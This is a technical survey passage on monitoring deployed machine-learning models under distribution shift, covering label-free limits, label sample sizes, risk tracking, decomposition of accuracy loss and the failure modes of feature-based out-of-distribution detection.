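Inputs often change along with their correct labels, which gives a monitor some evidence even without labels. Garg and colleagues ask whether that evidence is enough to determine accuracy. They assume the analyst knows the reference distribution P(X, Y) and the deployment distribution P(X) exactly, which no operator does. Their Proposition 1 states that deployment accuracy is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible P(Y|X) in deployment.

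An analyst who knows P(X) and P(Y|X) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. But if two different versions of P(Y|X), A and B, both fit everything the analyst knows, there is at least one classifier whose accuracy the analyst cannot know. This classifier predicts "pneumonia" wherever A makes pneumonia more likely than B does, and "no pneumonia" elsewhere, so it is more accurate if A is true than if B is.

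That classifier need not be the hospital's detector, which might happen to have the same accuracy under A and B. But the proposition concerns methods that should work for any classifier. Garg and colleagues conclude that, for these methods, finding a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model. It follows (Corollary 1) that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right under label shift can be wrong under covariate shift, as the 87% and 82% figures for the same 310 positive tests illustrate.

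Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked when an operator can detect a change before the labels arrive. Gomes (2021), in *Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, summarizes the answer as depending on how the change affects P(X) and P(Y|X). If P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X) or about changes in it, unlabeled data can neither reveal the change nor improve the model.

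This limit also applies to a detector by Cerqueira and colleagues that Gomes describes. A "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a "teacher" model trained on labeled data, and the monitor treats a rise in the student's imitation error as a sign of concept drift. The imitation error depends only on the inputs and the two models, so it has the same distribution in both worlds.

### Why a stable relation can be too weak an assumption

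Covariate shift makes accuracy identifiable only if the reference data contain the inputs that occur in deployment. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show how much depends on this. They study the related task of learning a new classifier from labeled reference data and unlabeled deployment inputs, under three possible assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
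- The two sets of inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier in the class under consideration does well on both sets.

They prove that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough. For any learning algorithm and any amount of data, there is a case in which the resulting classifier has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough without covariate shift.

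The proof uses another pair of worlds. Suppose every reference patient was healthy, and the old laboratory machine reported a blood value only in odd hundredths (0.01, 0.03, 0.05), while its replacement reports only even ones. Both sets of values spread over the same range, so any interval contains nearly the same share of each. None of the reference values occurs in deployment, so P(Y|X) has not changed for any of them. The new patients could all be healthy or all be sick, and the algorithm would receive the same data either way. Whatever classifier it produces, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

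The example is artificial, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that something similar happens whenever there are far more possible inputs than cases in the samples. The same input then rarely occurs twice. No two X-rays are identical, so any set of answers for the new ones is compatible with covariate shift. So an operator who relies on covariate shift must also assume that similar X-rays have similar answers.

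Importance weighting has the same weakness. Ben-David and colleagues construct two tasks with identical reference data and identical deployment inputs. Training on the weighted reference cases lowers the deployment error from 100% to almost zero in one task, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other, where the correct answers have changed.

Unlabeled data can still be useful. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings in which most of the data a learner needs can be unlabeled, although the total grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists seven results on how hard domain adaptation is. The impossibility results among them all concern learners without labels from deployment, while the two results for learners with such labels concern how much data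 they need.

### How many labels a check requires

Labels remove the problem because they show directly whether the model was right. Suppose the hospital picks n recent patients at random, obtains confirmed diagnoses for them and counts the detector's errors. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ with 80% power at the 5% level, it needs approximately

n = [ ( 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

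For a fall from 90% to 85%, the numerator is 0.494 + 0.301 = 0.794 and the denominator is 0.05, so n is about 250. Among 250 patients, the hospital would expect 25 errors if accuracy were unchanged and 37 or 38 if it had fallen to 85%. It would raise an alarm at about 33.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 84% (the new guideline) | 180 |
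| 80% | 70 |
| 10% (every answer the opposite) | 2 |

The last row uses exact probabilities. If the hospital raises an alarm when the detector is wrong about both of two patients, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the power is 81%. Without diagnoses, the hospital could not detect the change from any number of X-rays.

The number of labels needed to detect a drop in accuracy does not depend on how many patients the hospital treats, how many pixels an X-ray has, or what kind of shift has occurred. But it grows with the inverse square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many labels. The labeled patients must also be a random sample. If doctors confirm diagnoses only when they doubt the detector, its error rate will be higher among the confirmed cases than among all patients.

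Detecting a drop in accuracy takes fewer labels than certifying the accuracy again. If the detector is wrong about 25 of the 250 patients, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an accuracy of only 82.3%, and an exact binomial calculation guarantees about 86%. To certify 88.8% again by the original method, the hospital would need another 10,000 labeled cases, with the detector correct on 90% of them.

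### Tracking the error as labels arrive

False alarms accumulate over repeated label checks, just as they do over repeated tests of the inputs. A hospital that repeats the 250-label check every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead control the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. Their method tracks the risk, which is the average of any bounded loss, such as the error rate:

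1. Choose a tolerance, such as 2 points of accuracy, and a total false-alarm probability δ. Split δ into two parts.
2. From the labeled reference data, compute an upper bound on the reference error that fails with a probability of at most the first part.
3. After each new label, compute a lower bound on the average error in deployment so far. Use a confidence sequence, so that the probability that any of these bounds ever fails is at most the second part.
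4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

With 10,000 reference cases, an observed error of 10% and half of δ = 0.05 assigned to step 2, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 11.4%, and adding the 2-point tolerance sets the alarm threshold at 13.4%. If the true error never exceeds the reference error by more than 2 points on average, an alarm requires one of the two bounds to fail, which has a probability of at most 5% over the whole life of the model.

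The guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded loss, but it does not restrict how the distribution changes. The data can keep drifting, and P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network trained on clean MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and moved others sideways. Only the moved digits consistently caused a harmful increase in loss, although they look the least damaged to a person.

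Averaging over the whole deployment period can delay an alarm. If the error is 10% for the first 1,000 labels and 20% for the next 1,000, the average is still only 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test does. This weakens the false-alarm guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm, so setting δ to 0.0001 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses the same problem and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

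### Adding synthetic labels to a few true ones

True labels are scarce, and another model can label any number of cases at little cost. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. A second model produces synthetic labels for all cases, and a few randomly chosen cases also receive true labels. The error estimate is

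η × (synthetic error on unlabeled cases) + (true error on labeled cases) − η × (synthetic error on labeled cases)

Here "synthetic error" is the share of cases in which the monitored model disagrees with the synthetic label, and η sets how much the estimate relies on those labels. Suppose the model's synthetic error is 12% on 1,500 unlabeled cases and 11% on 100 labeled ones, while its true error on the labeled cases is 15%. With η = 1, the estimated error is 12 + 15 − 11 = 16%.

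The estimate is unbiased even if the synthetic labels are bad, because the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution and the two synthetic terms cancel on average. Good synthetic labels reduce the random variation, so the operator can raise an alarm sooner. Zhang and colleagues choose η from past data and apply the same kind of confidence sequence as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

In the experiments, one true label and 15 unlabeled cases arrived at each step. Gradually adding noise to CIFAR photographs pushed the classifier's average error over the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the method with true labels alone at about step 800, while a method without labels never did. In a second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and its error crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at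 about step 500 and the method with true labels alone at about step 530.

The savings are modest, at 40 of 200 true labels in the first case and 30 of 250 in the second. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The delays also depend on the quality of the synthetic labels. In the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeling model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

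Suppose the second model applies the old guideline perfectly, while the true labels follow the new one. The synthetic error is still 10% on both sets of cases, but the true error on the labeled ones averages 16%, so the estimate averages 10 + 16 − 10 = 16%. The synthetic labels help because the labeled cases are needed only to estimate how often the two guidelines disagree. With plenty of unlabeled cases, this cuts the variance by more than half, and 42 true labels give about the same precision as 100 would on their own. The paper's method loses part of this advantage because the combined estimate can take a wider range of values, which loosens its confidence bounds.

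Without true labels, only the first term remains, and the estimate is 10%. A better second model cannot solve this, because its synthetic labels depend only on the inputs. The same applies to a large language model that judges another model's answers. Its verdict depends on the question, the answer and its own training, and none of these differ between two worlds with the same inputs. An operator could give the judge the new guideline, which would supply the missing information about P(Y|X). But the operator would first have to know that the guideline had changed, and would still need true labels to check that the judge applies it correctly.

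### Late, costly and disputed labels

Tan and colleagues object that labeling is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible, and that an operator wastes labels whenever the model turns out to be stable. Labeling does take time and money, but 250 labels a year is about five a week, which many hospitals could manage for a tool they use on thousands of patients. The labels also aren't wasted if the model is stable, since they provide direct evidence that it still works. The objection is stronger when an operator runs hundreds of models or needs to detect a loss of 1 or 2 points.

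Delay is harder to deal with. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues write in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* that most concept-drift detectors monitor whether predictions are right or wrong and need labels as promptly as possible. Some labels never arrive. Risk tracking remains valid with late labels, but it can't raise an alarm before they arrive. At the streaming service, a sudden failure would go undetected for at least 37 days.

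Operators can sometimes use part of an outcome before the rest is known. The stock-ranking model in Sanderink's study predicts returns over 20 days. A monitor that compared the rankings with returns over only part of that period had an AUROC of 0.796, against about 0.55 for pooled predictions of the model's error. For certain kinds of market break, it raised an alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slower monitor based on complete outcomes. Operators who use partial outcomes have to assume that early results are a good guide to final ones. Early labels can also mislead when they arrive sooner for some outcomes than for others. For example, a subscriber who leaves on the first day has a label at once, while one who stays has none until the period ends.

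Labels can also be wrong. Two radiologists may disagree about an X-ray, and treatment can alter the outcome that later serves as the label. If labels are wrong at random 5% of the time in both reference and deployment data, a true error of 10% is measured as 14%, and a true error of 15% as 18.5%. The hospital can still detect the increase, but it needs about 400 labels instead of 250. If the labelers' standards shift between the two periods, the hospital can't tell from the comparison whether the detector got worse, because a stricter radiologist has the same effect on the measured error as a worse detector.

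### What the model's errors reveal about concept drift

Even with labels, there is no universal detector of changes in P(Y|X), and Hinder and colleagues show in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* why watching a model's loss does not provide one. Their theorem covers any class of yes-or-no classifiers with a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The mismatch between drift and loss goes in both directions:

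- On any set of more than 4(d + 1) inputs, the correct answers can change without affecting either the best classifier in the class or its error.
- If the class is large enough, the inputs alone can change in a way that alters the best classifier's error, although every correct answer stays the same.

The first result comes from counting. A set of m inputs has 2^m possible sets of correct answers. The number of combinations of a classifier and its error count grows much more slowly with m, so for large m two different sets of answers must share the same best classifier and the same error. In the hospital, for every hundred patients, a new guideline might make the detector wrong about five it used to classify correctly and right about five it used to misclassify. The error would still be 10%, even though the relation between X-rays and diagnoses had changed.

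For a certificate, the loss is the right thing to watch in both cases. If the error is still 10%, the certified figure still describes the detector's overall accuracy. If more complicated cases raise the error to 17.5%, the hospital needs an alarm even though P(Y|X) has not changed. The theorem matters more when the hospital has to decide what to do next. The hospital cannot tell from a higher error rate whether P(Y|X) has changed, in which case the old training data are out of date, or whether the cases have become more complicated.

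Hinder and colleagues also found that commonly used loss-based detectors perform badly in practice. They built streams from standard datasets in which the correct answers changed at only one point. On electricity-price data, one detector raised false alarms in an average of 5.4 of the seven stretches where nothing had changed. Another, used with a different model, raised them in an average of only 0.3 stretches and caught the real change 84% of the time, but on forest data it caught the change only 18% of the time. Most of these methods come from research on models that retrain themselves continually, where a false alarm only triggers an unnecessary update. The methods lack the lifetime limit on false alarms that risk tracking provides.

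In the same experiments, a detector that used only the inputs raised at most 0.21 alarms on average in the stable stretches. As one would expect, it also flagged many changes that did not affect the correct answers. Hinder and colleagues therefore suggest using the inputs to find when something may have changed, then testing with labels whether P(Y|X) did. This concentrates labeling where it is most likely to matter, but it misses drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so an operator still needs some randomly chosen labels from periods without alarms.

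## How often the correct answers change while the inputs look the same

An operator should decide how many labels to buy in periods without alarms based on how often the correct answers change while the inputs do not. The two-worlds proof shows that no label-free monitor can detect such a change if P(X) stays exactly the same, but it does not show that such changes are common. If they almost never happen, a few labels a year are enough as a precaution. If they happen often, a monitor without labels offers little protection.

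### Why a changed relation usually leaves a trace

P(Y|X) often changes because the correct answer depends on something the system does not record. Call this missing variable C. Then

P(Y|X) = sum over all values c of P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X)

The relation changes whenever C becomes more or less common among people with the same recorded inputs, even if its effect on the answer stays the same. Suppose a model uses census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Among people with identical records, 60% of those who speak English well earn that much, and 20% of the others do. Where 90% of these people speak English well, 56% of the whole group earn more than $50,000. Where 25% speak it well, 30% of the group earn that much.

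Optimists argue that the correct answers rarely change without the inputs changing too. For example, a region with fewer English speakers probably also has different jobs, working hours and education levels, so P(X) differs as well.

Proposition 5 in the 2018 paper by Lipton and colleagues shows when a test of a classifier's outputs can use such a trace. For any fixed classifier with predictions Ŷ,

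same P(X, Y) ⟹ same P(X) ⟹ same P(Ŷ)

Black-box shift detection can pick up concept drift as well as label shift, but only when the inputs also change in a way that alters how often the classifier gives each answer.

A model can make the same proportion of positive predictions even when its inputs and the correct answers have changed. If a pneumonia detector flags 17% of patients in two different periods, the flagged patients and their correct diagnoses may still differ between those periods.

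### Evidence that the visible change limits the hidden one

The optimists' best evidence comes from psychology experiments. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, 680 studies at 65 sites in all. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from one site and only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the other to predict a range for the second site's result. They then checked whether the actual result fell inside that range.

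Ranges calculated by assuming no difference between sites missed the actual result too often. So did ranges adjusted for the participants' characteristics, which means that P(Y|X) had changed as well. But when Jin and colleagues measured both changes on a standardized scale, the change in P(Y|X) was often smaller than the change in P(X). They then used the visible change in P(X) as an upper limit on the hidden change in P(Y|X). The resulting ranges were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ranges.

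Jin and colleagues claim this limit only for settings like these, where every laboratory tries to follow the same protocol. They exclude cases such as one study recruiting students and another middle-aged people. If the limit held everywhere, pure concept drift would be impossible, because the relation could not change unless the inputs did. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random differences between sites add up without favoring any direction. A new diagnostic guideline does not fit that model, because it is a single deliberate change to P(Y|X).

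### Fraudsters and overnight changes

Pessimists cite such deliberate changes. A medical society can redefine a disease from one day to the next. A new treatment can save patients who would previously have died, so a model that predicts deaths becomes wrong about them even though the same kinds of patients arrive.

Solozobov (2026) argues in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that fraudsters deliberately change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. The operator may learn which transactions were fraudulent only 30 to 180 days later.

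Whether this change is visible without labels depends on whether the old kind of fraud continues. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transactions are fraudulent. A detector catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 495 legitimate ones, so it flags about 1.3% of all transactions. If every fraudster switches to purchases that look exactly like ordinary ones, the detector flags only 0.5% and catches about five frauds. The operator would notice the drop in alerts but could not tell whether the fraud had stopped or was now better hidden.

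Now suppose the old fraudsters carry on and a new group adds 1,000 disguised frauds. The detector flags 1,300 of 101,000 transactions, still about 1.3%. The share of fraud it catches has halved, from 80% to 40%, but the share of unusual-looking transactions has fallen only from 1.00% to 0.99%. No test of the inputs has a realistic chance of detecting this change.

Solozobov argues from fraudsters' incentives rather than a count of cases, so the argument shows that hidden drift is a serious risk in fraud but not how often it occurs.

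### Splitting a loss of accuracy in two

With labels from both the reference data and deployment, an analyst can calculate how much of a loss comes from the inputs and how much from the relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition) for this. It compares the model's error rate on the same kind of input before and after the shift, which is possible only for inputs that occur in both datasets. The comparison therefore uses a "shared" distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

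S(x) is proportional to P_ref(x) × P_dep(x) / ( P_ref(x) + P_dep(x) )

Let e_ref(x) be the model's error rate on input x under the old relation and e_dep(x) its error rate under the new one. The increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

1. **Inputs:** average of e_ref over S, minus its average over the reference data.
2. **Relation:** average of e_dep over S, minus the average of e_ref over S.
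3. **Inputs:** average of e_dep over the deployment data, minus its average over S.

In the earlier example, 80% of reference cases were routine, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% were complicated, with an error rate of 30%, so the total error was 10%. Suppose the share of complicated cases rises to half, and a new guideline adds 6 points to both error rates. The error in deployment is then 23.5%. The shared distribution contains 68% routine cases, and its average error is 12.9% under the old relation between inputs and answers and 18.9% under the new one. The error therefore rises by 2.9 points from the reference distribution to the shared one, 6.0 points when the relation changes, and 4.6 points from the shared distribution to the deployment one. The change in the relation accounts for 44% of the total increase.

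Analysts approximate S by reweighting the cases with the same kind of classifier used in importance weighting, giving the most weight to cases that could plausibly have come from either dataset.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X), and adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and applied it to all ages, DISDE correctly attributed the drop in accuracy to a change in the inputs.

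The relation term is an average, so changes can cancel out. If a guideline causes as many new errors as it removes, the term is zero even though P(Y|X) has changed. The method measures how much drift harms accuracy, but it can underestimate how often the relation changes.

There are other ways to split a loss. Economists have long used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to divide differences between groups in a similar way, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out that changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers can make each other's effects worse. Its method gives each change a share of the total loss, but the analyst must know which variables cause which.

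### Losses between places and over time

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE to models that use census and traffic records. They trained the models on data from one place or period and tested them on another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 train-test pairs. Changes in P(Y|X) caused more than half of the loss in 87% of these pairs, and more than 60% of the loss in 70% of them. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 80%, for pairs in which changes in P(Y|X) were the main cause. The table shows the seven examples the researchers examined most closely.

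| Data | Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
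| Income, with ages resampled | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% |

These results are a problem for anyone who assumes covariate shift. In the Puerto Rico example, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and changes in the inputs explain only about 1.1 points of that drop. An operator who corrected for the inputs alone would have expected an accuracy of roughly 80.6%.

However, the figures do not show how often the answers change while the inputs look the same, because the inputs almost certainly differed between most of these places. With the researchers' 20,000 Californian and 4,000 Puerto Rican records, a KS test raises an alarm if the distribution of a single feature differs by 2.4 percentage points. An input monitor would probably have raised an alarm in such cases without indicating how large the loss was. The 169 pairs also include only failures, because the researchers counted only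 pairs with a large loss.

Monitoring usually follows a model in one place over time, and the shift from 2010 to 2017 is the closest example. It is also the only one of the six natural shifts in which changes in the inputs caused most of the performance loss. This fits the optimists' view, but it is one comparison on one task.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 7,650 pairs of US states on three census tasks. Changes in P(Y|X) were again common, but all of these shifts were between places. Adapting a model to each new state with 32 labeled examples improved performance on the health-insurance task by 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases, where P(Y|X) had changed most, compared with 1.2 points on average.

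### Why the answer depends on which inputs the system records

Liu and colleagues suspect that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data because relevant variables are missing. They tested this on the shift from California data to Puerto Rico data by adding a feature for how well people speak English. The performance loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1.

Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on what the system records. Adding the language feature turns much of the difference between the two places from a change in P(Y|X) into a change in P(X), which a two-sample test can detect. An operator may be able to make hidden drift visible by recording another variable, but someone has to think of that variable first.

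Images and text usually contain most of the information people need to label them, so Liu and colleagues expect strong changes in the relation between inputs and labels to be rarer there unless the labels are very noisy. Cai and colleagues' results on satellite photographs fit this expectation. They trained a standard classifier to recognize land use on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. Changes in the images' features accounted for the largest part of its drop in performance. Medical images could be an exception, because an X-ray does not show everything that determines a diagnosis, and the criteria for the diagnosis can change.

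### Simulated drift in credit and fraud data

Two studies of risk decision systems tested monitors on drift that the researcher created. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* uses 1.37 million loans that the US lending platform Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. A model trained on the 2008 loans predicted defaults in each later year, and four monitors tracked it without labels. They measured changes in the model's scores, in the borrowers' features, in the uncertainty of the predictions and in the model's confidence. The first two used the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in banking:

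PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

To simulate pure concept drift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards, and left the borrowers' features unchanged. If a model was right 80% of the time, reversing a random quarter of the outcomes would lower its accuracy to 65%. All four measures were identical to those for the original data in all ten years. In another test, Solozobov added noise to three features, and the monitors gave identical results with and without reversed outcomes.

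The two-worlds proof already implies this result, which Solozobov describes as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. The result provides no evidence about how often loans change in this way.

In the original data, which contain real changes, the PSI of the features was above 0.50 in every year from 2009, twice the alarm threshold of 0.25, and by 2012 all four monitors were raising alarms. The share of borrowers who defaulted rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. Some of that rise may have come from a different mix of borrowers and some from a change in P(Y|X), but the monitors could not separate the two. The inputs to this model had changed so much that an alarm gave no new information.

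Solozobov's companion study of about 590,000 online transactions, collected over 182 days, used the same kind of simulation. The monitors detected every simulated change that affected the features and none that affected only the labels. In the original transactions, the PSI of the features stayed below 0.07, so the inputs were nearly stable. Hidden drift would matter most in this situation, but random label changes do not reproduce what fraudsters do.

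### Real changes over time

Maia Polo and colleagues used their KL formula to split the shift in real credit data into changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). The data were monthly records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, labeled by whether each person fell 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The inputs drifted from the start. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the first months of the COVID-19 crisis, P(Y|X) made up a larger share of the total shift. The researchers suspect that banks caused this by giving customers more time to pay and lowering interest rates.

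This supports the pessimists' claim that a relation can change quickly because of a decision that has little to do with the inputs. But it was not pure concept drift, because the inputs were changing too. An input monitor might already have been raising alarms for months, in which case the lender could not have learned from a February alarm that something new had happened. To calculate the split for February, the lender would have needed labels that were not complete until around the end of May.

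Sanderink describes two real failures of a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks connected with AI. The model is scored by the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. Its median over 20-day periods was about 0.09 during development. Over 90-day periods, its average fell to about −0.07 in 2021, when small investors drove up "meme" stocks, and to almost exactly zero in 2024, when investors moved between AI stocks. Market volatility, a common warning sign among traders, revealed neither failure. A rule based on volatility did no better than guessing at separating the model's good days from its bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.449. An index based on the accuracy of recent rankings scored 0.721.

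These failures may reflect weak monitors rather than concept drift that the inputs could not reveal. The detectability bound in the same paper does not rule this out, because it works in only one direction. Volatility is only one property of the inputs, and pooling predictions for at most 100 stocks that tend to move together gives much less information than pooling them for 10,000 separate images. In the last 14 months of data, the pooled predictions did somewhat better than before, which Sanderink attributes to a simultaneous change in the inputs. The study covers one model and one group of stocks, in a simulation on historical prices.

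### What a fair estimate would require

These studies show that P(Y|X) often changes between places and sometimes changes quickly over time. None of them counts how often a deployed model loses accuracy while a reasonable test of its inputs raises no alarm. A study that did so would need to meet several conditions:

- It would follow a sample of deployed models over time, chosen before anyone knew which of them would fail.
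- It would label randomly chosen cases in every period, including periods without alarms.
- It would run an input test with a known power on the same data.
- It would report how many periods had a harmful loss and no alarm, as a share of all periods and as a share of the periods with a harmful loss.

Hidden losses can be rare across all periods and still make up a large share of failures. If 1% of periods have a hidden loss and another 1% have a loss that the inputs reveal, the monitor misses half of all failures.

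Such a study would need many labels. Suppose it checks 100 models monthly for 12 months, or 1,200 checks in total, and in 12 of those checks accuracy has fallen by 5 points without an input alarm. With 250 labels per check and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the study would detect about 10 of the 12 drops, but it would also report about 59 that didn't happen. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false findings to about one, but each check would then need about 600 labels, or 720,000 in total.

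Lenders, insurers and subscription services could do this more easily, because most of their labels arrive eventually. They could replay past months as if the outcomes were still unknown, record which months would have triggered an input alarm, and then use the outcomes to find when the model's performance actually dropped. The Lending Club data would allow this only for loans the company granted, since rejected applicants have no repayment record.

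An average rate of change across many industries would be of limited use to any one operator. The pattern that Jin and colleagues found depends on nobody deliberately causing the change, so fraud systems need a separate count. A hospital would learn more from the history of its guidelines, treatments and coding rules, which would at least show when P(Y|X) had probably changed.

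## What a detector misses when it uses the monitored model's own features

Monitors can also miss changes that are obvious in the inputs. Many test only a representation of the inputs, often the monitored model's features or outputs, and some input changes don't affect that representation.

Let φ be the function that turns an input x into its representation φ(x). It usually sends many inputs to the same point. If some inputs at a point become more common and others at that point become rarer by the same amount, the distribution of φ(X) stays the same. In general,

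TV( φ(X) in reference, φ(X) in deployment ) ≤ TV( X in reference, X in deployment )

where TV is the total variation distance. Every event in the representation, such as "the third feature is above 2", is also an event in the inputs, because it picks out the inputs whose third feature is above 2. The reverse is not true, since no event in the representation can separate two inputs at the same point. The left side is therefore the largest difference in probability over a smaller set of events. The same holds for each layer of a neural network, so the distance can shrink from layer to layer but never grow.

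Le Cam's bound also applies to batches of representations, so if their distribution has not changed, a monitor that uses only the representations does no better than raising alarms at random.

### Dogs with the features of trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. If a dog matches the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently call it a truck.

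Suppose a road camera photographs 500 cars and 500 trucks a day, and a classifier labels 95% of each correctly. Then 100 dogs replace 100 of the trucks. Anyone looking at the photographs would notice the change, but the classifier's features for the dogs have the same distribution as its features for the trucks. The classifier therefore gives the same mix of answers with the same confidence as before, and black-box shift detection raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate. Accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5% because the classifier is wrong about every dog.

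The relation between images and correct answers has not changed, since a picture of a dog never showed a truck. But the relation between features and correct answers has:

P(Y | φ(X) = z) = sum over all x with φ(x) = z of P(Y | X = x) × P(X = x | φ(X) = z)

Nearly all images with truck features used to show trucks, but now about a fifth of them show dogs. A covariate shift in the images has become pure concept drift in the features. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for a missing variable, which here is whatever the representation leaves out.

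Mapping different inputs to the same point in feature space is often useful. If all the inputs at a point have the same correct answer, a shift among them cannot affect accuracy, and a monitor that does not detect it avoids a pointless alarm. If their correct answers differ, the model still gives them all the same prediction, so it must get some wrong. A monitor that uses the same features cannot detect a shift from the inputs the model gets right to the ones it gets wrong.

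### Why training discards the difference

Training gives a classifier little reason to keep features that do not help it separate the classes in its data. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem about "single-domain" data, where every training image is of the same general kind, such as a microscope slide of colon tissue. They divide an input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which mark it as a tissue slide at all. They assume that training minimizes

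I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here z is the representation, y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Domain features are the same for every training image, so they provide no information about the label. Keeping them would increase the first term without improving the second, so the best representation contains no information about them.

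Real networks do not compress their inputs this completely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the lost information directly, and that a detector may also fail because it uses the available information badly. In their experiments, they scored images by how unsure a colon-tissue classifier was. The threshold that caught 95% of foreign images, such as handwritten digits and street numbers, also flagged 53% of ordinary tissue images. This happened even though the network had started from weights trained on a wide variety of photographs.

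### The critique of out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection aims to determine whether a single input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Li and colleagues argue that the usual feature-based methods instead measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and that the usual uncertainty-based methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its known classes to choose.

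A common feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

distance(x) = min over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the features in class c and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

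To find out how much of this failure lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even for the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard set of new classes. Li and colleagues call the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 irreducible. But a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better, so the shortfall is an upper limit on what the features have lost.

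Real detectors did worse than the linear classifier, largely because they also use irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

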